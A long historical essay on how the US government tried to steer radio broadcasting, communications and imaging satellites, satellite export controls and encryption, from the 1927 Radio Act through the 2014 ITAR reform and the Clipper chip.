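In December 1926 Congress passed a stopgap resolution that made licence-holders give up any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one for each zone of the country, which could refuse licences, set power and hours, and move stations. The commission was to grant a licence when doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Private companies could use a channel but not own it. The Act also barred the commission from censoring programmes, though Henry Bellows, a commissioner, admitted that choosing who could broadcast was "in effect, a censorship of the most extraordinary kind".

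The Federal Radio Commission's first chairman was Rear Admiral Bullard, who had persuaded GE not to sell its alternators to Marconi. He had no staff, hardly any money and no power to buy stations out. The commission cleared the Canadian channels and gave nearly every station a new assignment from 15 June 1927. It said publicly that interference would continue unless at least 400 stations closed, but it closed almost none. Reception improved in the big cities, but rural listeners still heard whistles because distant stations shared channels at night.

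Congress made the commission's job harder in March 1928 with the Davis amendment, which required each zone to have an equal share of licences, channels, hours and power. The zones had roughly equal populations, except that the western one had less than half as many people as the others. It also had nearly fourteen times the area of the north-eastern zone. The commission told 164 stations, 91 of them in the crowded Midwest, to prove that they deserved their licences. The Federal Radio Commission (1928) reported that 81 kept their licences without penalty and 62 lost them, more than half of those 62 because they did not appear to argue their case.

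The full reallocation took effect in November 1928. It reserved 40 channels, eight to a zone, each for a single powerful station at night, and packed smaller stations together on the rest. This benefited well-equipped commercial stations, many of them linked to the new national networks, and probably rural listeners, who depended on distant signals. It hurt small stations and many run by colleges, churches and unions, because the commission favoured applicants with good equipment, money and continuous programmes. Ernst had predicted in 1926 that the law would operate "for private profit and for stabilization of investment".

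The commission did not always favor big companies. It refused to let GE's station WGY in Schenectady, New York, keep its unlimited hours, though the D.C. Circuit sided with GE on appeal in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929). The commission also never made the deep cut in stations it had called for, and it still counted 599 in 1933 (Federal Radio Commission, 1933). Unlike Hoover, it could stop people from broadcasting, but it mostly used that power to give the leading broadcasters what they had been asking for since 1925.

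### The antitrust case against RCA

The government also turned against RCA, which it had helped to create. By 1926 RCA and its partners were quarrelling with AT&T over who could do what in broadcasting. According to Weeks's thesis on the period, AT&T sold its radio properties to RCA, including the New York station WEAF for $1 million, and RCA's new subsidiary, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), built a national network.

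In May 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the patent pool and the shareholdings that tied RCA to GE, Westinghouse and AT&T. Federal officials were not united. A letter in the trade newsletter Heinl Radio Business Letter (1930) complained that a cabinet secretary had appeared at RCA's consolidated plant in Camden, New Jersey, while the Attorney General was challenging the consolidation in court.

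The companies settled in November 1932, days before the trial. GE and Westinghouse gave up their RCA shares and their seats on its board, and the partners' patent licences stopped being exclusive. RCA kept the factories and NBC. RCA had good reason to settle, because the Radio Act allowed the commission to take licences from a company that a court found guilty of monopoly. The settlement ended the joint control that had worried officials since the early 1920s, but it left RCA independent, with the largest broadcasting network in the country.

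### Did interference prove that regulation was necessary?

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase challenged what had been the standard account for decades, that private broadcasting had produced chaos and only federal control could end it. He wrote that interference occurs when nobody has an enforceable right to a frequency, just as two people cannot use one field for wheat and for parking. He argued that the government could define the rights, sell them and leave the rest to the market. According to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*, when he took the idea to the Federal Communications Commission, the radio commission's successor, the first question was whether it was all a big joke.

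Hazlett agrees with Coase about markets but thinks Coase was wrong to blame ignorance. Broadcasters were buying and selling channels before 1927, and officials told senators so. More importantly, a court had begun to protect broadcasters' channels. In the autumn of 1926 another Chicago station moved close to the frequency of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, and the *Tribune* sued. Judge Francis Wilson of the county court reasoned that WGN had built up a business on its wavelength, much as a shop builds up a trade name, and that the earlier user had the better right. He ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. A few months later the federal commission chose the same separation for stations in the same city. Hazlett thinks Congress acted quickly because such rulings could have left politicians with nothing to hand out. The Act protected the large broadcasters from newcomers and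 gave Congress influence over them.

The Federal Radio Commission's refusal to add channels to the broadcast band is good evidence that congestion was not the real problem, since more channels were the obvious remedy for it. The commission cited the inconvenience to listeners, and the industry argued that they would have to buy new sets, but listeners who kept their old sets would have been no worse off.

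Moss and Fein accept that lawmakers understood property rights, but think Congress rejected them because it feared that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, rivals could start new ones, but the number of radio stations was limited. Senator James Couzens of Michigan worried that one buyer could acquire all of Chicago's licences. Moss and Fein also point to the Act's limits on foreign ownership, which left fewer possible buyers for a station and so did nothing for the broadcasters who supposedly wrote the deal. Senator Clarence Dill, the Act's author, said the purpose had always been "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths". Reason (2024) quotes this as evidence of a power grab, but it fits Moss and Fein's account just as well.

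Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, makes a more practical objection. He concludes that property rights would have brought more service to cities but substantially less to the countryside, given how radio waves travelled on the frequencies then in use and the limits of the equipment. The *Tribune* case suggests why he may be right. WGN asked for protection from stations within 100 miles, but signals travelled much further at night, and a farmer listening two states away ran no station and so had no claim to the wavelength.

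The interference of 1926 shows that somebody had to be able to exclude newcomers, but not that a commission had to choose the broadcasters. The same channels had worked tolerably well for three years under a rule of first come, first served. It is much less certain that courts could have excluded newcomers. The *Tribune* ruling was a temporary order from one county judge, and Hazlett himself accepts that it could not settle a national question. Hoover had been asking for legislation for years before the ruling, so it can better explain why Congress hurried than why it legislated. By 1934, when Congress re-enacted the 1927 law within the Communications Act, members had seen how the commission used its power. Hazlett (2014) treats the re-enactment as a sign that they had intended the results.

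### Britain's licensing law

Britain had an effective licensing law before it had any broadcasters. The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 made it an offence to run a radio station without a licence from the Postmaster General, who could refuse one. In 1920 the Post Office used this power to stop Marconi's experimental broadcasts from Chelmsford. A Post Office official, F. J. Brown, then visited the United States and attended Hoover's first conference.

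When British manufacturers applied to start stations in 1922, the Post Office told them to agree on a joint scheme. Six large firms, including Marconi's, led the formation of the British Broadcasting Company, which began broadcasting that November. Under the Post Office's terms, the company could not sell advertising time and was funded by a share of the ten-shilling licence fee that every listener owed, plus a royalty on sets. Enforcement was patchy, since many people built their own receivers and paid neither the fee nor the royalty, and the Post Office had to revise the terms in 1923. But nobody set up a rival transmitter on a better wavelength. At the start of 1927, weeks before Congress passed the Radio Act, the government replaced the company with a public corporation in which the manufacturers had no part.

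Britain's approach was far more successful than anything Hoover managed at getting owners to do what they would not have chosen. The law was not the only reason. Britain is small enough for a few stations to cover, and the Post Office already ran the telegraphs and most of the telephones, so a broadcasting monopoly looked normal. The drawback for listeners was that they had only one British broadcaster. In the early 1930s, those who found the BBC's Sunday programmes too solemn began tuning to Radio Normandy and Radio Luxembourg, which sent English programmes and advertisements across the Channel from transmitters that the Postmaster General could not license or close.

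## Satellites from Comsat to export controls, 1962–2014

In 1962 Congress gave a new satellite company, Comsat, the kind of charter RCA had lacked, and officials got most of what they wanted from the company. The government controlled every American rocket that could reach orbit, which gave officials an advantage the Navy had lacked. Starlink's owner, by contrast, builds its own rockets. Three later attempts to steer satellite technology had more mixed results.

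### AT&T's satellite and the government's company

In 1954 John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, estimated that a communications satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at a time. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, carried 36 and cost $30 million to $50 million, so Pierce wondered whether a satellite might be worth a billion dollars.

In 1960 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite, and planned to follow it quickly with a working system. The historian David Whalen writes in *Communications Satellites* that the request surprised officials, who had no policy to apply to it. By mid-1961 American firms were building three rival designs. AT&T was building Telstar with its own money and would pay NASA to launch it. NASA was paying RCA to build a similar satellite, Relay, and Hughes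 Aircraft to build a very different one, Syncom. Telstar and Relay would circle a few thousand miles up and pass out of view, so a continuous service would need dozens of such satellites. Syncom would use a geosynchronous orbit, more than 20,000 miles up, where a satellite takes 24 hours to go round the Earth and so stays above roughly the same place.

AT&T's Telstar satellite reached orbit in July 1962 and relayed signals between Maine and France. AT&T already dominated American long-distance telephone service and had begun arranging ground stations with the European telephone authorities that shared its cables. If officials had done nothing, the company would probably have owned the first commercial satellite system.

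Congress disagreed about who should own communications satellites. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee led a group that wanted public ownership. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, with support from AT&T and RCA, wanted to leave satellites to business, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* recounts. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which became law on 31 August, set up a private, for-profit company under unusually close supervision.

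Telephone and telegraph carriers could own at most half of Comsat's shares. Anyone else could buy the rest, at no more than $100 a share in the first offering, but no outside investor could hold more than 10%. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T, the largest shareholder, could choose at most a fifth of the board.

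The government also kept other means of control over Comsat, whereas RCA's directors had merely let an admiral attend their meetings. The president had to approve Comsat's articles of incorporation and would supervise its dealings with foreign governments. The FCC could regulate its rates and had to approve its technical plans and any new shares. If the Secretary of State advised that service to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it.

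Comsat raised $200 million, enough for dozens of satellites in lower orbits. AT&T and RCA offered to build such a system together, combining the best features of Telstar and Relay. Comsat turned them down, partly because of cost, and bought a geosynchronous satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes. It launched Early Bird on 6 April 1965, and Whalen puts the satellite's capacity at almost ten times that of the undersea cables at almost a tenth of the price. Comsat's choice is good evidence that the Act changed something, because a company partly owned by AT&T rejected AT&T's design for one that NASA had paid to develop.

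The Act also called for foreign participation. On 20 August 1964 the United States and other countries signed agreements creating Intelsat, an international consortium that would own the satellites and run the global system. Comsat represented the United States, held about 61% of the consortium at the start and managed the satellites for the other members. The other members accepted this unequal arrangement largely because the Americans had the rockets and the working technology. Comsat's share and its management role shrank under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973.

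Officials had wanted a worldwide system as quickly as practicable, with private money and foreign partners, and they got it. Intelsat completed its global coverage in July 1969, days before the first Moon landing. The Act's drafters had also asked for attention to poorer countries, which a company seeking the busiest telephone routes would probably have left until last. In an anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978) claimed that it had more than fulfilled its duties. The booklet was self-promotional, but the dates support the claim reasonably well.

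One disappointment was that Comsat mostly sold capacity to the telephone companies, which then sold calls to the public, so the carriers had much influence over how much of the saving reached their customers. Another was that domestic service came late. The ABC television network proposed a satellite to distribute its programmes in 1965, but the proposal was unsuccessful, and Canada launched the first domestic communications satellite in geosynchronous orbit in 1972. RCA leased circuits on it until its own satellite was ready. The Act had expressly left room for domestic systems separate from Comsat's, so regulators probably caused most of this delay.

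Without the Act, Americans would still have telephoned Europe by satellite in the 1960s, but AT&T would have owned more of the system. The system would probably have reached fewer countries at first and might have used lower orbits for some years. Congress succeeded in steering the technology largely because it acted before AT&T had a commercial network to defend, while the company still needed a government launch and an FCC licence.

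### Selling Landsat

Comsat had telephone companies waiting to buy its capacity, but Landsat, the government's programme for photographing the Earth's land surface, had far fewer customers who could pay. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972. In the 1970s the government charged $8 to $50 for a photographic print and $200 for a digital tape, and took in about $3 million a year.

Officials at NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, planned to take over the programme and make it pay for itself. They expected that raising prices five- to tenfold would easily cover the cost of handling the data on the ground and eventually bring in $30 million to $40 million a year. Assuming that sales would grow steadily at these higher prices and that foreign receiving stations would pay higher fees, they projected $140 million a year by 2000.

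Congress passed a law in 1984 to transfer Landsat to private business, and in 1985 NOAA gave the contract to EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes and RCA. EOSAT won the right to sell images from Landsats 1 to 6 and set their prices, as the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, explained in 1992. It was also to develop new satellites with a federal subsidy, which officials hoped it would eventually no longer need. This reversed the usual problem, because the government already owned the technology and was trying to persuade a private company to take it over.

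NOAA raised prices and EOSAT raised them again, until a full digital scene from the newest sensor cost more than $4,000. Researchers bought far fewer images, and some made do with coarser ones from weather satellites. Others could buy from France, which launched its SPOT imaging satellite in 1986.

Congress had made EOSAT's position harder with a rule in the 1984 law that probably looked fair. The company had to publish its offers in advance, could not sell raw data exclusively to anyone, and could not set prices that favoured one class of buyer over another. It could offer volume discounts only if they reflected real savings. A business that sold to both oil companies and universities would normally charge them different prices, but the rule left EOSAT little room to do so. If it charged everyone enough to keep the business going, it would lose the researchers, and if it charged what researchers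 could afford, it would lose money.

The subsidy was unreliable too. In 1989 NOAA ran short of operating money and nearly switched the satellites off. Congress found in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 that nobody could fully commercialise Landsat in the foreseeable future, and that uncertainty over its funding and management had put American leadership at risk. The Act returned the programme to federal management. It kept commercialisation as a long-term goal, but by the time the Congressional Research Service published its overview *Landsat*, the government was giving the images away.

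The Landsat sale failed by the government's own standard, and it did not take resistance to make it fail. A steadier subsidy might have kept EOSAT going longer, but federal agencies were among its main customers, so the Treasury would still have been paying for much of Landsat, through image purchases instead of a budget line. Without the sale, the government would have kept running the satellites, the arrangement it returned to in 1992, and researchers would have had several more years of cheap images.

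### Buying the view of Afghanistan

The 1992 law also gave private companies a clearer way to license their own imaging satellites, and in 1994 the Clinton administration agreed to let them sell much sharper pictures. Officials wanted American firms to lead a market that French and Russian sellers had already entered, but they did not want an enemy to buy photographs of American troops. The licences therefore let the government order a company to stop collecting or selling images of an area during a crisis, a power that became known as shutter control.

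Space Imaging, a Colorado company, launched the Ikonos satellite on these terms in 1999. Its pictures showed objects as small as a metre across, and newspapers and broadcasters could buy one for $500, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Journalists' groups regarded shutter control as censorship before publication, which the Supreme Court has nearly always held unconstitutional. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* records that the Radio-Television News Directors Association promised to go to court the first time the government used shutter control.

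When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the war zone, and officials did not use shutter control. The agency paid $1,912,500 a month, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*, plus $20 per square kilometre for the images it took. Under the contract, Space Imaging would not "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the pictures to anyone else, the military-communications magazine SIGNAL reported. UPI (2001) called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control" and reported that in November the agency extended the deal for 30 days and said it would withhold the pictures until at least 5 January 2002.

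The government had the legal power to order Space Imaging to withhold the pictures, but it paid for exclusive rights instead. The contract avoided a lawsuit that the government might have lost, and a loss could have ended that power altogether. It also gave Space Imaging, which was short of money and would have earned nothing from an order, a reason to cooperate. Agency officials said that they needed the pictures for the war, and no doubt they did. But an ordinary purchase would have supplied the pictures, so military need does not explain why the rights were exclusive.

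At the time, the weekly Creative Loafing Tampa suggested another motive. It dated the decision to 11 October, after reports of heavy civilian casualties near Jalalabad, and noted that the pictures were sharp enough to show bodies on the ground. It also reported that the two sides had backdated the contract to the start of the bombing. The timing lends some support to that motive, though a mapping agency might well have taken a few days to arrange such a purchase anyway.

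The deal succeeded in blocking a use of the technology. For a few million dollars, the Pentagon kept Ikonos pictures off the market for at least the first three months of the war. Without the deal, newspapers would probably have published close-up pictures of bombed sites within days. But it was possible only because Space Imaging was the one American company selling images that sharp. An Israeli company already had a satellite in orbit that could photograph objects about two metres across, and on 18 October 2001 a second American company, DigitalGlobe, launched a satellite that could take sharper pictures than Ikonos. As more sellers entered the market, exclusive rights would cost more and cover less of it.

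### Two Chinese rockets and an American law

Leung (2019) argues in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* that as a strategic technology matures, governments consistently try to stop companies from passing it to foreign rivals. Satellites fit this pattern well. NASA had paid Hughes to develop the geosynchronous satellite, and by the late 1990s Congress was trying to control what information Hughes shared with China.

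American firms began launching satellites on Chinese rockets after the Reagan administration allowed this in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress required the president to declare each such launch in the national interest, and armed guards watched the satellites until lift-off.

Two federal departments could control satellite exports. The State Department runs the munitions list, which covers arms, and its rules for listed items are known as ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department runs a more flexible list of products with both civilian and military uses. Satellites had long been on the munitions list, but presidents moved some communications satellites to Commerce in 1992 and the rest in 1996. (Encryption software went through a similar transfer in the same years.)

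On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed just after lift-off. A year earlier another Long March had failed with a Hughes satellite on board. The insurance broker wanted an outside review of the Chinese explanation before it arranged cover for more launches, so the Chinese launch company invited experts from Loral, Hughes and several other firms. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that nobody from the US government took part.

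The experts doubted the Chinese engineers' conclusions and gave them a preliminary report that identified two other possible points of failure and recommended further tests. The Pentagon later judged that this advice very likely led China to the true cause, and that Loral and Hughes had provided a defence service without a licence. The advice mattered because much of what makes a rocket reliable for launching satellites also makes a missile reliable.

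Several members of Congress blamed the transfer of satellites to Commerce, but the crash came before the transfer took effect in autumn 1996. Hoffner's paper mistakenly places the crash after the transfer. The transfer also did not loosen the rule that the companies broke. The State Department kept control of information about rockets throughout, and an export licence for a satellite did not cover it. Existing law already allowed officials to punish the companies, and they later did so with heavy fines.

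A House committee under Christopher Cox of California investigated these and other leaks to China. Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list in October 1998, while the committee was still at work, and the change took effect on 15 March 1999. The committee's public report did not appear until May 1999, but official accounts, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), often credit it with the change.

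The 1998 law also took away the president's power to reverse the decision. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that satellites and their parts were the only products with civilian uses that Congress required the government to treat as arms. Federal monitors now had to oversee technical exchanges at most foreign launches, at the manufacturer's expense. In Russia, once workers had moved the satellite to the rocket, the manufacturer still had to guard the empty table that had held it. American rocket engineers, however, could legally discuss with Russian engineers how to modify a Russian engine without a monitor present.

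### The "ITAR-free" satellite

The rules also applied to satellites built abroad. A European manufacturer that put even one American part from the munitions list into a satellite needed US permission to send the satellite to another country. No other country controlled foreign-built satellites this way. The United States was also the only space-faring country that controlled every part modified for use in a commercial satellite.

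European manufacturers could avoid these controls by leaving out American parts. The French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched one of its satellites in April 2005. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a year-long European Space Agency study of ITAR's effects led to a new version of a star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, with French components in place of American ones.

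American suppliers complained more about delay and confusion than about refusals. The State Department turned down fewer than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006, but firms surveyed by the Air Force Research Laboratory estimated that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because approvals took so long. Permission to share technical information took more than three months on average. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) found that 336 organisations had avoided exports because of ITAR. One called itself the "supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries, and another had declined to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite firm because it could not tell whether the rules covered them.

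The Bureau's respondents estimated that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. These totals may be too high, because companies that wanted looser rules were estimating their own losses, and some of them probably counted contracts they would not have won anyway.

### Did the controls cause the fall in the American market share?

Critics of the controls usually cite the decline in the American share of the satellite business. That share did fall, but the size of the decline depends heavily on what is counted. The figures below for 1994 to 2006 come from the Air Force Research Laboratory, except the order figures, which come from an industry column in Via Satellite (2000). The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015).

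| American share of | Before the controls | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% | 69% | 63% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% | – | – |
| The same, geosynchronous only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% | – | – |
| Orders for commercial geosynchronous satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | – | 65% | 57% |

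The controls cannot explain much of the first drop. Customers usually order a satellite two or three years before its launch, and the industry counts the revenue in the year of launch, so most of the satellites in the 1999–2001 column were on order before March 1999. The fall in orders in 2000 fits the timing of the controls better, and Via Satellite's columnist did blame the export rules, but seven months of orders is a small sample.

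In the late 1990s, two American companies, Iridium and Globalstar, were launching dozens of small satellites for their telephone networks. Nearly all were American-built, which also inflated the American share before the controls began. Among geosynchronous satellites alone, the share fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 19 for all satellites. Six of those ten points were lost by 1999–2001, when most launches still reflected older orders, which leaves four for the period when the controls were fully in force. The controls may have reduced the share by more than that, since it might otherwise have recovered, but these figures do not show that it would have.

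Hoffner also points to the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar and ended plans for another large American network. A slump reduces the American share of the market only if it hits American firms' customers harder than other firms' customers. This one probably did, because the failed networks had bought mostly American satellites.

Hoffner's best-known argument is that the American share of revenue recovered to 69% in 2013, higher than before 1999, while satellites were still on the munitions list. This is weaker than it looks, because the American share could rise when the Pentagon launched expensive satellites, even if American firms were losing customers abroad. The Satellite Industry Association reports that 75% of American manufacturers' revenue in 2014 came from US government contracts, which foreign firms had little chance of winning. The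 same problem affects the fall from 63% to 42%, which critics of the controls often quote. Orders for commercial geosynchronous satellites are a fairer test, and American firms won 65% of those in 2013. This supports Hoffner's claim that the controls had not done lasting damage to the main manufacturers.

The clearest losses were in China. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Chinese operators had ordered no satellites subject to the American rules since 1999, but had placed more than six orders with European and Israeli firms, which the article valued at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. It also says that fear of delays pushed Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab governments, and Telesat Canada towards the European manufacturer Astrium. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. But the article notes that many operators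 are partly state-owned, and that governments often buy satellites for diplomatic reasons or to support their own manufacturers.

The ITAR-free satellites were also less independent of American suppliers than their makers advertised. The State Department found that the Spacebus 4000, the most successful of them, contained American parts that suppliers such as Aeroflex, a New York firm, had sold without the required licences. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had dropped the ITAR-free line.

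American firms probably lost their Chinese customers and some orders from allied countries because of the controls. The controls were also a heavy burden on small suppliers, for whom a licence could cost more than the sale was worth. They do not seem to have caused most of the fall in market share, since European manufacturers had government support and would have gained ground anyway.

### What the controls achieved, and the reversal of 2013–14

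The 1998 law was meant to keep American technology from helping China's missiles, and market share does not measure whether it did. The law succeeded in stopping American companies from supplying satellites for Chinese rockets, which also ended the technical contact that came with those launches. But according to the Pentagon, the most damaging advice had already reached Chinese engineers in 1996. Giving such advice without a license was already illegal before the 1998 law and would have remained illegal without the new law.

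The law did little to stop China from acquiring satellites themselves. Chinese operators bought them from Europe and Israel, and China developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Departments of Defense and State concluded in 2012 that keeping ordinary satellites on the munitions list did little for security and disadvantaged American firms. They also said that when foreign buyers avoided American parts, officials in Washington learned less about what other countries were putting into space.

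If Congress had not acted, American firms would have kept some of the Chinese market, though the president would still have had to approve each Chinese launch. Closer supervision of the engineers who dealt with Chinese launch companies would have addressed the leak more directly than reclassifying all satellites and their parts.

Congress returned the decision on satellite export controls to the president in a defence law for 2013. SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reported in May that the resulting rules moved most commercial and scientific satellites and their parts to the Commerce list. The change for satellites took effect that November. Allied customers could expect fewer delays.

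As a condition of the reform, however, Congress had kept the embargo on China and several other countries in force for these satellites and their parts. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the reform, later explained that no American component could go to China, however minor, even inside a foreign-made satellite. In 2002 a European manufacturer with one American part in its satellite had needed Washington's permission to launch it from China, and after the reform such a manufacturer still had no realistic chance of getting that permission.

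## Encryption and the US government, 1975–2000

The munitions list that Congress put satellites back on in 1998 had also long covered encryption. Officials found encryption much harder to control than satellites, which need a rocket to launch, because a person could carry the software across a border on a floppy disk that looked like any other, or carry the mathematics in their head.

### Keys and key length

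To encrypt a message, a computer combines it with a key, which is a large number, by following a fixed procedure called an algorithm. Someone with the right key can reverse the procedure, but someone without it can try every possible key until the message makes sense, so security depends partly on how many keys there are. Computers store keys as strings of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. Long keys may not protect a message if the algorithm is badly designed, but key length is easy to write into a rule, and many of the arguments of the 1990s were about it.

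Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had a near monopoly on cryptography in the United States. The government classified the most advanced techniques and the commercial market was small, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Private users also had trouble sharing keys. Sender and receiver needed the same secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, so someone had to deliver it, often by courier. An army could arrange that, but two strangers doing business usually could not.

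In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method, public-key cryptography, that lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over an open line. Each person has a pair of linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key, which its owner keeps secret, can unscramble it. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published the first practical system of this kind, known as RSA.

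Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered public-key cryptography a few years before the Americans did, but it stayed secret because they worked for an intelligence agency. The Americans worked at universities and published in journals that anyone could read, so the NSA could no longer assume that it would learn of important results first or control who else learned of them.

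At about the same time, the government was giving businesses an encryption method. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on an IBM design, for unclassified federal use. At the NSA's urging, IBM cut the key from 128 bits to 56 and changed some of the internal workings, and many people suspected that the NSA wanted a code it could break. The shorter key made DES weaker, but according to the National Research Council, some of the other changes seem to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few researchers then knew about.

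Leung says the controversy discouraged many companies from using DES. Many others adopted it, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 DES products. By then the agency had come to regret the standard's success. It announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and offered secret algorithms in sealed chips as a replacement. Banks, which had already paid for DES equipment, objected. In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for civilian standards to the standards bureau, which renewed DES the next year over the NSA's objections.

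### Pressure on researchers

The NSA first moved against open research by approaching the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for most of it. In 1977 the NSA told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research at the NSF, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over work on cryptography. Leung recounts that Weingarten challenged the claim and the NSA settled for a chance to review grant proposals. The NSF agreed, but warned that this kind of monitoring was bound to miss things because the results the NSA found most troublesome tended to turn up by accident in theoretical computer science.

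In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, warning that papers on encryption at its planned conference at Cornell University might break export law. The National Research Council describes the warning as unofficial. Researchers from Stanford consulted their university's lawyers and presented their work anyway.

In 1978 the NSA imposed secrecy orders on patent applications by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance inventor. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed defence agencies to do this, but until then they had used it on government researchers and people who had already agreed to secrecy. Davida went public, his chancellor denounced the NSA for obstructing academic freedom, and the agency withdrew the order. It withdrew Nicolai's after a similar outcry in the press. The NSA had the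 legal power to keep both orders in place, but it was not willing to fight a university and the newspapers to do so.

In 1979 Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, publicly warned that "unrestrained public discussion" of cryptography could seriously damage the agency's ability to intercept foreign messages. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a study group to consider restrictions on publishing. The group rejected compulsory limits and proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication.

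Many researchers voluntarily sent their papers to the NSA before publication. According to Leung, the agency suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them, and the National Research Council found no lasting chilling effect on research. Vermeer considers this the period when the government handled encryption well, because officials had talked openly with academics and persuaded them that national security was a legitimate concern. That seems a fair description of the mood, but it is less clear that the NSA gained much beyond an early look at work that would have been published anyway.

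The system also depended on everyone cooperating. In the late 1980s the NSA asked Xerox to suppress a paper on fast encryption algorithms by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Xerox complied, but a reviewer who objected leaked the paper onto the internet, and the NSA dropped its request.

### How the Clipper chip was to work

In 1992 AT&T gave officials a more immediate worry by announcing an encrypted telephone that used DES. It was the first such phone marketed by a major corporation, and police who tapped it would hear only noise. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different encryption chip, Clipper, which the government had designed. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) stated the aim of giving companies and citizens stronger encryption than DES while keeping the government's ability to carry out lawful wiretaps.

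The method was key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a key with a third party. The White House's directive and the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) describe how it was to work:

1. A contractor, Mykotronx of California, programmed each chip with a serial number, an 80-bit key unique to that chip, and a "family key" that the chips had in common.
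2. The government split the unique key into two parts. NIST would hold one, and an office of the Treasury Department, the Automated Systems Division, would hold the other. One part alone was useless.
3. When somebody made a call, the chip scrambled it with a key for that call. It also sent out the call's key, scrambled with the chip's unique key, and the serial number, scrambled with the family key.
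4. Investigators who wanted to listen first needed legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order. They then recorded the scrambled call and used the family key to read the serial number.
5. They sent a written request to both agencies, giving the serial number, the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it would last. A lawyer on the case had to confirm that the wiretap was valid.
6. Each agency sent its part of the key. A special device put the two together, recovered the call's key and unscrambled the recording.
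7. When the authority for the wiretap ended, the device would lose its ability to read that chip.

The algorithm, Skipjack, was secret. Officials said it had to be, because anyone who knew it could build a device that used the strong encryption without the escrow.

Nobody had to buy a Clipper device, so the administration relied mainly on government purchases to promote the technology. The Justice Department planned to buy several thousand Clipper phones with money from forfeited assets, which might lower the price and start a market. In February 1994 NIST adopted the design as a voluntary federal standard so that agencies could specify it in contracts. The State Department also promised to make Clipper products easier to export than other strong encryption.

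### Why buyers refused it

The Justice Department bought about 9,000 devices. According to Leung, everyone else had bought fewer than 8,000 by late 1995, when most people accepted that the scheme had failed.

In *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST reported that nearly all of the 298 comments from companies and individuals opposed the standard. That total is a poor measure of public opinion because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. The responses from 22 industry organisations are better evidence of what likely customers thought. Nineteen complained that officials had not explained how the system would operate, and 15 objected to the secret algorithm, Skipjack. NIST had asked outside experts to examine Skipjack, but most buyers would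 have had to rely on their judgement.

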